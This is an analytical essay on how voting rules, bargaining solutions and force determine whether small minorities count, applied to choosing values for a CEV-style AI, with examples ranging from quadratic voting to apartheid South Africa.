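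Casella and colleagues measured total welfare on a scale from 0, for deciding at random, to 100, for always choosing the side with more at stake. Compared with majority rule, storable votes raised total welfare by 2 points when values were shared and lowered it by 10 points when they were independent. The gain with shared values should in theory have been 7 points, and it fell short partly because several players in one session voted almost at random. Overall, the minority did much better, while total welfare fell only a little and sometimes not at all. However, the researchers set everybody's values on a common scale, so the experiment avoided the problem of comparing one person's feelings with another's.

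Whether people on the same side care about the same things matters even more in a large population. If strength of feeling varies independently from person to person, any two large groups will care roughly equally on average, so the bigger one will have more at stake in total. The researchers conclude that only minorities whose members care strongly about the same things have a claim to protection on grounds of total welfare. Ruth's ten would qualify, since they all care most about animals.

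They lose because they are few. In the version with two proposals, nobody can cast more than three votes on either, so the ten could cast at most 30 and the ninety would always beat them. The researchers calculate that when values are shared, a minority has no chance against a majority more than one and a half times its size. A longer series of decisions would help. If everyone had ten votes for ten decisions, Ruth's group could put all 100 of its votes on the forests and beat ninety people casting one each. But it would then have no votes for the other nine decisions, and it would still lose on the forests if the ninety expected this and cast two each.

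*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used more realistic data, from student elections at Columbia University, to estimate what would have happened if each student had received one bonus vote. When a minority felt particularly strongly, it had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest, and when it won, total welfare had an 85–95% chance of rising. The benefit was smaller and less reliable when both sides felt equally strongly.

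### Quadratic voting

The economist Glen Weyl developed quadratic voting, in which people buy votes with credits. Casting v votes on one question costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and ten cost 100. People should keep buying votes on a question until the next one costs more than it is worth to them. The cost of the next vote rises roughly in proportion to the number already bought, so if everyone thinks an extra vote has the same small chance of changing the result, someone who cares twice as much will buy about twice as many. The vote totals then come close to a sum of utilities, on a scale that the budget sets.

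With 100 credits each, Ruth's ten could cast 100 votes on the forests by spending everything they had. That would beat ninety people who cast one vote each, but the ninety could win by casting two each, for 4 credits apiece. With 100 storable votes per person, where each vote costs the same, the ten could cast 1,000, and the ninety would need to cast 12 each to beat them. The rising price of extra votes under the credit system makes it harder for a small group to win by putting everything into one question.

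*Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2018) compared the two systems using the preferences of two samples of Californians on four initiatives prepared for the 2016 ballot. In two sets of 10,000 simulated elections, minorities won at least one initiative 30–35% of the time under both systems. Both also produced higher average welfare than majority voting. In the discussion-paper version, quadratic voting gave minorities more victories than storable votes did and raised average welfare further, but minorities also won more often when the majority had more at stake.

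The effect of any budget also depends on how somebody divides up the questions. If somebody split the forest question into ten, one for each kind of habitat, Ruth's group could cast only three quadratic votes per person on each. It would lose all ten by 90 to 30, even if each of the ninety cast just one vote per question.

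## Bargaining and what happens if it fails

Votes and sums both let a large enough group ignore Ruth. Bargaining seems to treat her better, because a bargain needs everyone's agreement. If people can't agree, they get the fallback, which game theorists call the disagreement point. It might be the status quo, a war, or whatever someone picked by lot decides. People can hold out for good terms only if they could live with the fallback. So Ruth's right to refuse might be worth a lot or nothing, depending on how bad the fallback is for her.

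### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard solution to bargaining problems in 1950. For each possible agreement, work out how much each person gains compared with the fallback, and multiply the gains together. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome, or lottery over outcomes, with the largest product. If person 1 has utility u₁ from the agreement and d₁ from the fallback, and so on for all n people, it maximises

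(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

among the agreements that leave nobody worse off than the fallback. In the running example, the ninety all have the same gain and so do the ten, so the product is the majority's gain to the power of 90 times the minority's gain to the power of 10. Numbers still matter here, but only as exponents.

Because the procedure multiplies people's gains, a small change raises the product if the percentage increases in their gains add up to more than the percentage decreases. The procedure therefore doesn't need a common scale for people's utilities. If we double all of Ruth's utilities, her gain doubles under every agreement, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

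### Four fallbacks

Suppose first that the fallback is worth 0 to everybody, as it could be in a wrecked world where most of wild nature is gone and the surviving animals still suffer. At A, the ten gain nothing, so the product is zero. At the compromise, C, each of the ninety loses only 5% of their gain and the ten get something. Adding a 1% chance of B would then lower the gain of each of the ninety by 1% and raise that of each of the ten from 0.4 to 0.406, or by 1.5%. The percentage losses add up to 90 × 1 = 90 and the percentage increases to 10 × 1.5 = 15, so the bargain stops at C.

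Ruth gets 0.4. When we added up utilities, her group needed two more members to get C, but here even a group of five would get it. If she were alone against ninety-nine, she would still get a 20% chance of C.

Now suppose that if bargaining fails, a lottery picks one of the hundred to decide everything. This random-dictator fallback gives everyone their proportional share, which is 0.9 for each of the ninety and 0.1 for each of the ten. The bargain is a lottery between A and C:

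1. Let q be the probability of C. Each of the ninety gets 1 − 0.05q, which is a gain of 0.1 − 0.05q. Each of the ten gets 0.4q, which is a gain of 0.4q − 0.1.
2. The ten break even at q = 0.25. The ninety would break even at q = 2. No probability can be that high, but the figure shows how far they are from wanting to walk away.
3. On a straight line between two outcomes, the product is largest at the point that divides the distance between the break-even points according to the size of the groups. The ten are a tenth of the people, so they get a tenth of the distance: q = 0.25 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.25) = 0.425.
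4. Ruth gets 0.4 × 0.425 = 0.17, and each of the ninety gets about 0.98.

Her fallback is better than before, but she does worse because the majority's fallback has improved much more. The ninety can expect 0.9 without her, so they have little reason to make concessions.

Under a third fallback, the majority gets A if the talks fail. The ninety like A best, so they will refuse anything else. Ruth can still veto a deal, but then she gets A, which is worth 0 to her.

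For the fourth, we return to the random dictator and add the hostile option, H. Each of the ninety would choose H if the lottery picked them. The fallback is now worth 0.9 × 1.01 = 0.909 to each of them, and 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 1 = −8.9 to each of the ten. A is a huge gain for Ruth compared with −8.9. Adding a one percent chance of C would increase her gain by less than 0.05% but reduce the gain of each of the ninety by about 0.5%, so the bargain no longer includes C.

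The bargain also excludes H, but only narrowly. A one percent chance of H would raise the gain of each of the ninety by about 0.11% and lower that of each of the ten by about 1.12%. Summed over each group, the increases total 9.9% and the decreases 11.2%. The bargain ends at A and nobody harms Ruth, but the possibility of harm has reduced her result from 0.17 to 0. If one of her allies had joined the majority, making it 91 against 9, the bargain would have included a 9% chance of H.

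| If bargaining fails | Fallback for each of the 90 | Fallback for each of the 10 | Bargain | Each of the 10 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrecked world | 0 | 0 | C | 0.4 |
| Random dictator, no H | 0.9 | 0.1 | 42.5% C, 57.5% A | 0.17 |
| The majority gets A | 1 | 0 | A | 0 |
| Random dictator, with H | 0.909 | −8.9 | A | 0 |

The ten are equally few in every row. They go from a good compromise to nothing because the fallback changes.

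When real negotiators fail to agree, what happens depends partly on what they can do to each other. In a procedure like CEV, someone has to choose this fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) face the same choice in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, where moral theories bargain inside one person's head. They consider giving each theory its worst available outcome, letting a randomly chosen theory decide, and using something from outside the negotiation, such as doing nothing. Because there is no fact about what two theories would do if they failed to agree, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt look for the fallback that gives sensible results. Designers who chose a fallback for people this way would be deciding how much bargaining power each person has.

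### Taking numbers out

A different bargaining rule removes the effect of numbers. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975) proposed giving everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain from any acceptable agreement. If the fallback is worth 0 to everybody, each person in the running example could gain at most 1, so everyone must get the same utility. A lottery with about a 65% chance of C and a 35% chance of B gives everyone 0.61.

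The result would be the same if Ruth were alone against ninety-nine, so being outnumbered does not hurt her under this rule. A lack of power still can, because if the fallback gives the majority A, the others would accept only A, and she gets 0 again.

The ninety would have a reasonable complaint about a rule that gives one person a 35% chance of ending most of wild nature. The Nash solution gives more weight to larger groups, which seems fairer to them. Under both rules, people also have a reason to lie if the procedure has to ask them what they want. Exaggerating everything equally no longer helps, but pretending to dislike the compromise does. With a random-dictator fallback, Ruth's group could claim that C is worth only 0.2 to them. The Nash solution would then raise the chance of C from 42.5% to 65%, which is actually worth 0.26 to her. The ninety could also understate how much they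 like C, and if both sides did so, they might miss a deal that everyone would have preferred.

### A parliament of delegates

The version of CEV that critics have examined most closely takes its bargaining process from a proposal about moral uncertainty. In *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a person could act when unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks that theory is to be right. The delegates bargain, trade support and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

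If the most popular option simply won, the delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats could ignore the others. Bostrom therefore has the delegates falsely believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives them a reason to bargain with small groups. The parliament actually chooses the option with the most votes, so it never picks an unpopular one by bad luck. He thought someone who assigns 90% of the delegates to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism would mostly live selfishly, but might donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

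Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea with the example of Kira, who has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. In her parliament of 100 delegates, 40 represent a theory concerned only with human welfare and favour the pie. Delegates for three other theories strongly object to the pie, and the 10 who represent one of those theories also strongly object to the clams. Nobody strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on it, although only those 10 prefer it to both other dishes.

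Ruth's case works similarly. If the ninety and the ten each have one delegate per person, the delegates expect the random-dictator fallback lottery, which is worth 0.9 to the ninety and 0.1 to the ten. If they can vote only for A, B or C, the compromise is the only option both sides prefer to this lottery, so Ruth gets 0.4. Allowing them to vote for a mixture of A and C hurts her, because the ninety can then offer her just 0.17.

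But the lottery isn't real. If the talks broke down, A would get 90 votes and win for certain. Ruth has bargaining power because the designers have made the majority's delegates believe the lottery is real. Newberry and Ord point out that members of an actual parliament would eventually notice the deception, but that we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't.

The outcome also depends on how many questions are negotiated together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is torn equally between two theories and must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. One theory puts much more weight on preventing extinction, and the other puts much more on not killing. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, the Nash solution is a coin toss for each. If they bargain over both together, the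 solution can follow each theory on the choice that matters most under it. Ruth would likewise prefer a single negotiation about everything, in which she could give up a lot on other questions to get something for the animals.

Yudkowsky cited this model as a way for a small group to protect animals under CEV, by using most of its limited influence on that question. But the comparison between moral theories and people leaves out that some people want others to suffer, while a theory like utilitarianism does not include the aim of making rival theories suffer.

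### People who want others harmed

Cederborg builds his objection on this difference in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). He imagines a tiny number of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer as much as possible. A powerful AI has to decide what to do after delegates for all of humanity have bargained. The argument goes as follows:

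1. The delegates think that every vote has some chance of deciding the outcome. Without a deal, the fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment.
2. The AI could make that punishment so terrible that the heretics' delegates would accept almost anything to avoid even a tiny chance of it.
3. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.
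4. So nearly everyone votes for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

The lesser punishment could still be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg adds that people who want to inflict only minor harm can demand only something minor. The procedure therefore gives more power to people who want to do more harm.

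Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that the other 99% think hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If we count heaven as 1 and nothing as 0, the random-dictator fallback is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to each of the 99%, so they would rather have nothing. The 1% can therefore demand that the 99% give up the entire future, and the 99% would be better off agreeing. Yudkowsky concluded that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, potentially including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to build CEV.

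The −0.01 determines the most that the 99% would give up, but they might be able to give up less. Suppose hell is worth 1 to the 1%, having all the resources is worth 0.5, and other people's heaven is worth 0. Let q be the chance that the 1% get all the resources, with the 99% getting heaven otherwise. The 1% break even at q = 0.02, because 0.02 × 0.5 equals the value of their 1% chance of hell. The 99% break even at q = 1.01. If each person bargains separately, the Nash solution gives the 1% one hundredth of the distance between these points, so q is 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3%.

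That is three times what an ordinary 1% would get if they only wanted the resources, but it is far less than the whole future. However, it increases as hell gets worse. If hell is 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the 1% get a 12% chance of taking all the resources, and at 10,000 times they are certain to get them. Cederborg's conclusion therefore still holds under a rule that gives small groups little weight, provided the AI can make a bad enough hell, and it's hard to see what would prevent that.

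This works only if the fanatics' wishes are sincere. Delegates represent what people really want, so someone who only pretended to want a hell would gain nothing. Sincere fanatics would also be happy to carry out their threat, so others can't rely on the usual defence against extortion, which is to refuse the demand and trust that the extortionist doesn't want to follow through.

People can benefit from the same effect without wanting to hurt anybody. In the running example, the ninety value B at 0. Suppose instead that they loved wilderness so much that they valued B at −5. Their fallback under a random dictator, with no hostile option available, would fall from 0.9 to 0.4, and they would agree to C for certain. Ruth would get 0.4 instead of 0.17 because the others dreaded what she would do with absolute power, so a minority with mild and agreeable wishes would not have this advantage.

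### Repairing the procedure

Removing the lottery would stop the fanatics, because every delegate would know that a few votes for the maximum punishment could not win. But a majority that agreed on everything would again have no reason to bargain, so Ruth would get A, or H if it was available.

Another repair keeps the random dictator but allows only agreements that make everyone better off than if nobody had built the AI. The fanatics couldn't ask for a hell, because it wouldn't be an improvement for the people in it. The rule would also protect Ruth from H, but it might do nothing else for her. Without the AI, the forests would presumably carry on as they are, so the ninety would already have A, and neither B nor C would be an improvement for them.

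Cederborg thinks the rule would exclude every possible action once it covers billions of people. Two people are enough to produce this result. One is a fanatic who thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that a world run by an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world with no powerful AI. The other is a heretic who objects to the punishment. Any AI would make one of them worse off, the heretic if it punishes heretics and the fanatic if it doesn't.

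Most people who want others punished could probably be won over. Fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, which suggests that many of them will accept others doing well if they get enough in return. Some might give up the belief that makes them want the punishment after learning more. Still, a rule that requires everyone to benefit fails if one person in eight billion holds out. If the rule's designers excluded people whom nothing would satisfy, those who were almost impossible to satisfy would remain, and everyone else would have to offer them the most.

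Cederborg suggests changing which wishes the delegates can bargain with. Under his modified version, the AI takes a preference about a person into account only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics then has no effect, so nobody needs to make concessions to them to prevent the punishment. Cederborg presents this as a large family of possible designs, and he doesn't claim that it is enough to make an AI safe.

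In the running example, the filter works if the ninety like H because it hurts the ten. The ninety would go back to choosing A as dictators, and Ruth would go back to 0.17. The filter works less well if the ninety bear Ruth no ill will and H is a plan to spread wildlife to other planets. Their wish is then about planets, so it counts, and the bargain ends at A. The filter also doesn't directly help Ruth's animals, which have no delegates and can't approve or disapprove of anything.

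### Minding one's own business first

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed a procedure with two rounds of bargaining. The first round ignores what people want for each other. The second counts all their wishes, and if it fails, the result of the first round stands.

To set these wishes aside, Kosoy divides the world into three parts: a person's own experiences, x; everyone else's experiences, z; and everything else, y. If the person's utility is u(x, z, y), the first round replaces it with

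v(x, y) = the largest value of u(x, z, y) for any possible z

Kosoy calls this "denosing", because it takes people's noses out of each other's business. It treats everybody else's experiences as if they were already what the person would like. A fanatic who wants a comfortable life for himself and suffering for heretics is treated as if the heretics were suffering, whatever happens to them, so he has only his own comfort left to bargain for.

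The fallback in the first round is that everyone dies, which Kosoy thinks likely if nobody builds an AI with good goals. The second round uses people's original utilities, with the result of the first as its fallback. If the fanatic refuses any agreement in the second round, he and the heretics still get the comfortable life from the first, so one person holding out can no longer stop everything. The fanatic may well think he is worse off than in a world without the AI, but he can't make anyone compensate him for that.

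The second round still allows exchanges. If two people each have something in their private lives that disgusts the other but matters little to themselves, they can both agree to give it up. Kosoy wanted to avoid giving still more power to majorities, and would rather put up with objectionable things happening far away than let other people control everyone's lives.

Ruth's case is harder to fit in, because she cares about wild animals and Kosoy counts only people alive when the AI starts as participants. The animals therefore belong to y, and the first round keeps both her wishes about them and the majority's love of wilderness. The outcome for her depends on how people feel about extinction. If it is worth −10 to everyone on the running example's scale, the first round narrowly picks A. When the fallback is terrible for everyone, a change from A to C alters anybody's gain by only a small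 percentage, and the Nash solution comes close to adding up utilities. If extinction is worth −10 to each of the ninety but only −5 to each of the ten, the ten have less to lose, and the first round picks C.

In either case, H isn't chosen. Any wish to hurt the ten has no effect in the first round, and the ten can refuse H in the second. Even if the ninety wanted only to spread wildlife, H would be no better for the ten than extinction, so it wouldn't be chosen in the first round.

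The procedure has trouble with people who dread a future full of suffering so much that they would sincerely prefer extinction. They could refuse almost any agreement in the first round. Kosoy has suggested treating such people as if everything outside their own experience, including y, were also the way they wanted it. If Ruth believed that a universe full of wild animals was worse than no universe, this step would remove the one wish she cared about. She would keep her own pleasant life but have no influence over what happened to the animals.

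It is also hard to separate one person's experiences from another's. Someone might want a private life in which he watches a perfect copy of Steve suffer. The copy's suffering is part of what he experiences, so the first round wouldn't remove the wish. Kosoy hoped that a better mathematical definition could deal with such cases. If the AI had to ask people what they want, they could still misrepresent their wishes to get a better bargain, for example by claiming that some outcomes would be worse than death.

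### Is threat advantage a basis for justice?

These repairs all assume that it is wrong for people to get more because they could do more harm. Philosophers argued about this long before anyone applied bargaining theory to AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Richard Braithwaite was the first philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. In a lecture published as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), he asked how two neighbours who can hear each other through the wall, a classical pianist called Luke and a jazz trumpeter called Matthew, should divide their evenings.

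Braithwaite gave Matthew well over half of the evenings. Matthew prefers both men playing at once to silence, and Luke prefers silence. A simplified version using the Nash solution shows how this difference helps Matthew. Suppose each man values an evening alone with his instrument at 1 and an evening listening to the other at 0. If they can't agree, both play every night, which is worth 0.2 to Matthew and −0.2 to Luke. If they agree that Matthew plays on a fraction p of the evenings, he gains p − 0.2 and Luke gains 1.2 − p. The Nash solution maximizes the product of these gains, which is largest at p = 0.7, so Matthew gets seven evenings in ten. If Matthew hated the noise as much as Luke did, they would get five each.

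Braithwaite used a different method. According to *Review of Braithwaite Theory of Games Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, it built on work by Nash and especially by Howard Raiffa, whose scheme needs a meaningful way to compare the two bargainers' utilities. But in both versions, Matthew has the advantage because he can tolerate the fallback better.

John Rawls discussed the case in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and objected that giving to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice. He thought bargaining theory, which took the two men's preferences and circumstances as given, lacked a morally acceptable starting point. He returned to the phrase in *Justice as Fairness*, in a passage that Otsuka quotes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025). Rawls says there that a fair agreement between free and equal people must eliminate the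 bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, including political power and wealth. His own theory removes these advantages by having people choose principles without knowing their position in society.

A defender of bargaining can reply that people need a reason to keep an agreement. If a principle gives Matthew less than he could get by ignoring Luke and playing every night, he would be accepting a loss for nothing by following it. On this view, morality is an arrangement that benefits everyone who takes part, so its terms must depend at least partly on what they could get without it.

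David Gauthier defended a theory of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), but in his version the fallback excludes whatever people have gained by making others worse off. Part of his argument concerns masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves promise to keep serving them. Both sides would seem to benefit, since the masters would save the cost of force and the slaves would no longer be whipped. But once the slaves were free, they would have no reason to keep serving. Rational people won't voluntarily keep a bargain that rests on coercion once the coercion stops.

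This gives Gauthier a way to reject H and the fanatics' hell without giving up on mutual advantage. It works less well when a machine enforces the bargain, because the losers then can't stop cooperating. Rawls's objection doesn't depend on whether the losers can stop. Gauthier's theory would also disappoint Ruth, because he put animals outside a morality based on mutual advantage. They have nothing to offer in a bargain and can't make one.

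Both philosophers' arguments have less clear implications for a random dictator when nobody wants to hurt anyone. Everyone has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding, regardless of wealth, office or willingness to be cruel. Ruth still gets only 0.17, mainly because ninety of the hundred people disagree with her. Someone who thinks this is unfair has to object to counting people equally. But if it is fair, we still need an explanation for why she should get more when her neighbours are more afraid of her.

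## Force outside the procedure

People who can't agree on a bargain, or who dislike the result of a vote, may fight. Suppose Ruth's ten somehow won a fair vote for B, which would end most of wild nature, but the ninety had all the weapons. The ninety could ignore the result and keep the forests. A procedure binds only people who accept its result or can't resist it. So how much numbers matter depends partly on how many people it takes to enforce or stop a decision.

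### Voting instead of fighting

The political scientist Adam Przeworski argues in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999) that people who lose elections accept the result largely because they can infer from the count that they would probably lose a fight. If everyone is about equally strong and equally armed, 55 people will usually beat 45, and an election lets both sides find this out without bloodshed. The winners also learn from the count how many people might resist them if they took too much or cancelled the next election. Przeworski quotes the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who thought societies had adopted majority rule for the sake of peace, by giving authority to the side that already had the force.

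The chance of winning later also keeps losers peaceful. To isolate this effect, Przeworski imagines choosing governments by tossing a coin, so that the result doesn't reflect anyone's strength. Suppose two parties expect ten terms of government, with a fair toss before each. The winner takes 0.7 of a term's benefits and the loser 0.3. A party that loses the first toss can expect 0.3 from that term and an average of 0.5 from each of the other nine, or 4.8 in total. If it rebels and wins, it takes everything for all ten terms, which is worth 10. The table compares this party's choices with those of a group that never gets a turn.

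| Who has just lost | Value of accepting | Value of rebelling, before the cost of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| A party with a 50% chance of winning a fight | 4.8 | 5 |
| A party with a 40% chance | 4.8 | 4 |
| A party with a 90% chance | 4.8 | 9 |
| A group with a 10% chance that gets nothing in any term | 0 | 1 |

Evenly matched losers accept defeat if the harm they would suffer from fighting exceeds 0.2. The party with a 90% chance of winning a fight accepts defeat only if that harm exceeds 4.2, however few members it has. The last group would probably lose a fight, but it has more reason to start one than the party with a 40% chance, because it gets nothing from peace.

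Some of the evidence fits this. According to Przeworski, democracies are more likely to fall when one party holds more than two thirds of the legislature's seats, and they are most stable when the head of government changes every two to five years. These are correlations, and a country where one party dominates may already be in trouble for other reasons. National income made a much bigger difference than either seat share or turnover.

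If both sides know who would win a fight, they could divide everything according to their strength and never vote again. Przeworski objects that nobody can write an agreement that covers every future situation. Someone has to decide whatever the agreement leaves open, and a permanent ruler could use that power to weaken everyone else and then break the agreement. Taking turns in power prevents this. But a machine that could foresee most situations and enforce the terms forever would remove much of the reason for taking turns, so a settlement based on strength might last.

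Przeworski doubts that people obey election results because they feel that taking part obliges them to. If he is wrong, numbers could matter even where they don't predict who would win a fight. On his own account, a vote can mislead people about who would win, because it doesn't measure how hard each side would fight. Ruth's ten might fight much harder over animals than the ninety would over forests. He also points out that once war depends on professional soldiers and technology, the number of votes no longer shows which side would win.

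### White minority rule in South Africa

South Africa is a clear case of a minority overpowering a majority. White people were about a fifth of the population in 1948, when the National Party came to power and began to build apartheid, a system of racial rule. By the early 1990s they were about an eighth. The electorate in 1948 was almost entirely white, and even among those voters the National Party got fewer votes than its main opponent.

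The government kept control in several ways:

- Votes. Parliament moved black voters in the Cape Province to a separate roll in 1936 and did the same to voters it classed as Coloured in 1956. Both groups later lost even this separate representation.
- Land and movement. The law reserved most of the land for white people, and black adults had to carry passes that controlled where they could live and work.
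- Citizenship. The government assigned black South Africans to ten "homelands" and declared four of these independent. No other country recognised them, but on paper the policy turned millions of people into foreigners.
- Force. Police killed 69 people at a protest in Sharpeville in 1960, and the government banned the main black political organisations weeks later. It detained opponents without trial and conscripted white men into the army.

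The citizenship policy shows that a government able to rule without a majority may still want one. If most of the people under white rule had become citizens of somewhere else, the white minority could have claimed to be a majority of the remaining citizens.

The army was undefeated when apartheid ended. Black workers had become indispensable to the economy, and in the 1980s their unions organised large strikes. Revolts spread through the black townships from 1984, foreign banks refused to renew loans in 1985, and other countries tightened sanctions. The end of the Cold War weakened the government's claim to be holding back communism and left its opponents without Soviet support. Historians disagree about how much each of these mattered, but together they made minority rule increasingly hard to maintain. In 1990 the government lifted its ban on the African National Congress and released Nelson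 Mandela. Two years later, about 69% of white voters voted to continue negotiations.

In South Africa's first election open to all adults, in 1994, the African National Congress won about 63% of the vote. The white minority lost power but got better terms than its share of the vote would have given it. The interim constitution entitled any party with at least 5% of the seats to a place in the cabinet, protected property, and let existing civil servants keep their jobs for a time. The minority could still fight, so the majority had reason to make concessions in exchange for a peaceful handover.

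Black South Africans were always a large majority, but their numbers gave them much more power once they could organise strikes, because the government needed their work and the economy couldn't withstand losing it.

### Coalitions that rule by force

Force also decides who stays in a ruling group. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each person has some strength, and a group can expel everyone else if it has more than half the total strength of the people still in power. Expelled members cannot return, the survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their strength, and nobody can make a binding promise.

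Take four people with strengths 3, 4, 5 and 10:

1. Two people of unequal strength can't share power for long, because the stronger one has more than half the total and will expel the weaker.
2. People with strengths 3, 4 and 5 have 12 between them, so it takes more than 6 to expel anyone. No one can do that alone. Any two could expel the third, but then the weaker of the two would be the next to go. That person refuses, and all three stay.
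3. With the fourth person, the total is 22, and it takes more than 11 to expel anyone. The strongest has only 10. The other three have 12, so they can expel him, and they know from step 2 that they will be safe with each other afterwards.
4. He could try to split them by offering one or two of them a partnership. But in any such group he would have more than half the strength and could expel his partners, so they turn him down.

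The strongest person, with a strength of 10, loses everything, while the weakest keeps a share. With a strength of 13, he would have had more than half the total and could have ruled alone. He would also have done better with 4.5, because the group of 3, 4 and 4.5 would have been stable and strong enough to win. Its members would have preferred it to any stronger group because each would get a larger share of the spoils, and the person with a strength of 5 would have been excluded. People may therefore want to give up some of their power, if they can convince the others that they won't rebuild it.

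The same reasoning works for a hundred people of almost equal strength. A group is stable if no smaller stable group inside it has more than half its strength. One person is stable, two are not, and three are. Groups of four, five or six are not, because three of their members could expel the rest, but a group of seven is. The next stable sizes are 15, 31 and 63. A group needs more than half the total strength to expel the rest, so 63 people would expel the other 37. Small differences in strength would decide who was expelled, regardless of their values.

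The model assumes that people care only about their own share of the spoils, which may be roughly true of a military junta but fits Ruth's neighbours badly. If the ninety love wilderness for its own sake, they wouldn't get any more of it by expelling some of their own members, so they can trust each other in a way that people in the model can't. A group with shared values can therefore stay large, which is one reason people with unusual values should worry more about a majority united by shared values than about one that is merely greedy.

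### Whose preferences American policy follows

Power is usually less violent than this in a settled democracy, but money and organisation might still give some people much more of it than their votes would. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page looked for this effect in the United States in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated support for the change among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded which interest groups were for or against it.

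The government was more likely to make changes that more middle-income people supported. But this relationship almost disappeared when Gilens and Page also accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. On a common scale, the estimated effect was 0.76 for affluent people, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for middle-income people. The government made a change about 18% of the time when a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45% when four fifths did.

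This is weaker evidence of a small group overpowering a much larger one than it seems, because the two income groups usually wanted similar things and the estimates depend heavily on the cases where they differed. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) returned to the question and counted wins. Majorities of the rich and of the middle were on the same side on about 90% of the 1,779 questions. On the other 180 or so, the rich won 53% of the time. A fair coin tossed 180 times would often give a split at least that uneven.

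The two results are compatible because they measure different things. If 55% of middle-income people and 80% of affluent people want a change, Branham and colleagues count the groups as agreeing, but Gilens and Page can still ask whether the extra support among the affluent made the change more likely. Another reply, Peter Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, looks at issues where the two groups' levels of support differed. Even on those issues, policy ended up about where it would have if politicians had represented the middle class and ignored the affluent, because both groups usually gave the most support to the same policies.

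So it is still unclear how much affluent Americans overpower everyone else. Although they are few, they don't lose often, but this is mostly because their preferences resemble those of a larger group. Someone with Ruth's values doesn't have that protection. The data also can't show what would happen to a small group with money and very unusual aims, since people at the 90th percentile are mostly comfortable professionals who want fairly ordinary things.

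### Equal weights or weights by power

The builders of a CEV machine would have to decide how much weight to give each person's extrapolated volition. Arbital's two reasons for including everyone, fairness and avoiding a fight, can justify different weights.

A participant in a 2010 online discussion of CEV argued that giving everyone equal weight makes sense only as altruism. If the aim were cooperation, weights would depend on people's contributions or bargaining power, because those who could do well alone would need a better offer to join. Arbital's design seems to use both principles. Everyone counts equally in the main extrapolation, but the contributors who can veto its result count in proportion to their contribution.

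The Arbital commenter who listed rival ways of weighting people argues that if the purpose is to stop people from fighting over AI, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. The researchers, investors and regulators who would lose most from equal weights are also the people best able to defect.

People with the power to fight have more reason to reject equal weights if they strongly dislike the result and less reason if a fight would be dangerous. Suppose two rival projects are racing to build the machine. Each has a 40% chance of winning and imposing its own values, and there is a 20% chance that the race wrecks the world. The leaders of each project value a future shaped by their own values at 1, one shaped by their rival's at 0.2 and a wrecked world at 0. Racing is then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48 to them. If they value the result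 of equal weights at 0.7, they should accept it, even though each of them becomes one voice among eight billion. If they value it at only 0.3, they should race unless someone offers them more.

LessWrong users argued in 2025 about which of these cases is more realistic. One thought that a small number of powerful people, some of them representing whole countries, would probably negotiate an ad hoc division that favoured heads of state and employees of AI companies. He knew of no bargain that had ever given everyone in the world equal weight. Another thought that equal weight for every living person was the best available Schelling point, an option people can settle on because it stands out, even if it is nobody's favourite. He argued that more complicated terms would be harder to agree on and would make people more likely to race instead. He thought a fight was so much worse than any reasonable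 division that the details of the division hardly mattered.

They also disagreed about what existing democracies show. The defender of equal weights said that because much of the world already uses one person, one vote, extending it would be a relatively small step. A critic replied that governments had shared power because they needed people's labour and ideas, and might stop needing them. The South African case supports this reply, since strikes helped to win the vote there. Someone else observed that no country holds a referendum before launching nuclear weapons. However, choosing an AI's values might not have to be as fast as a launch.

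One participant defended equal weights as a strategy for people without much power. These people are most of humanity, and equal weights are a simple demand they can unite behind, much as the three weaker people in the coalition model can unite against the strongest. But if animal advocates refuse to join unless animals are counted, and others refuse unless their ancestors are counted, the alliance fails and the powerful decide. If Ruth gave up her demand to count animals, she would help prevent a future in which she has no say, but she would have only one vote in eight billion to protect them with.

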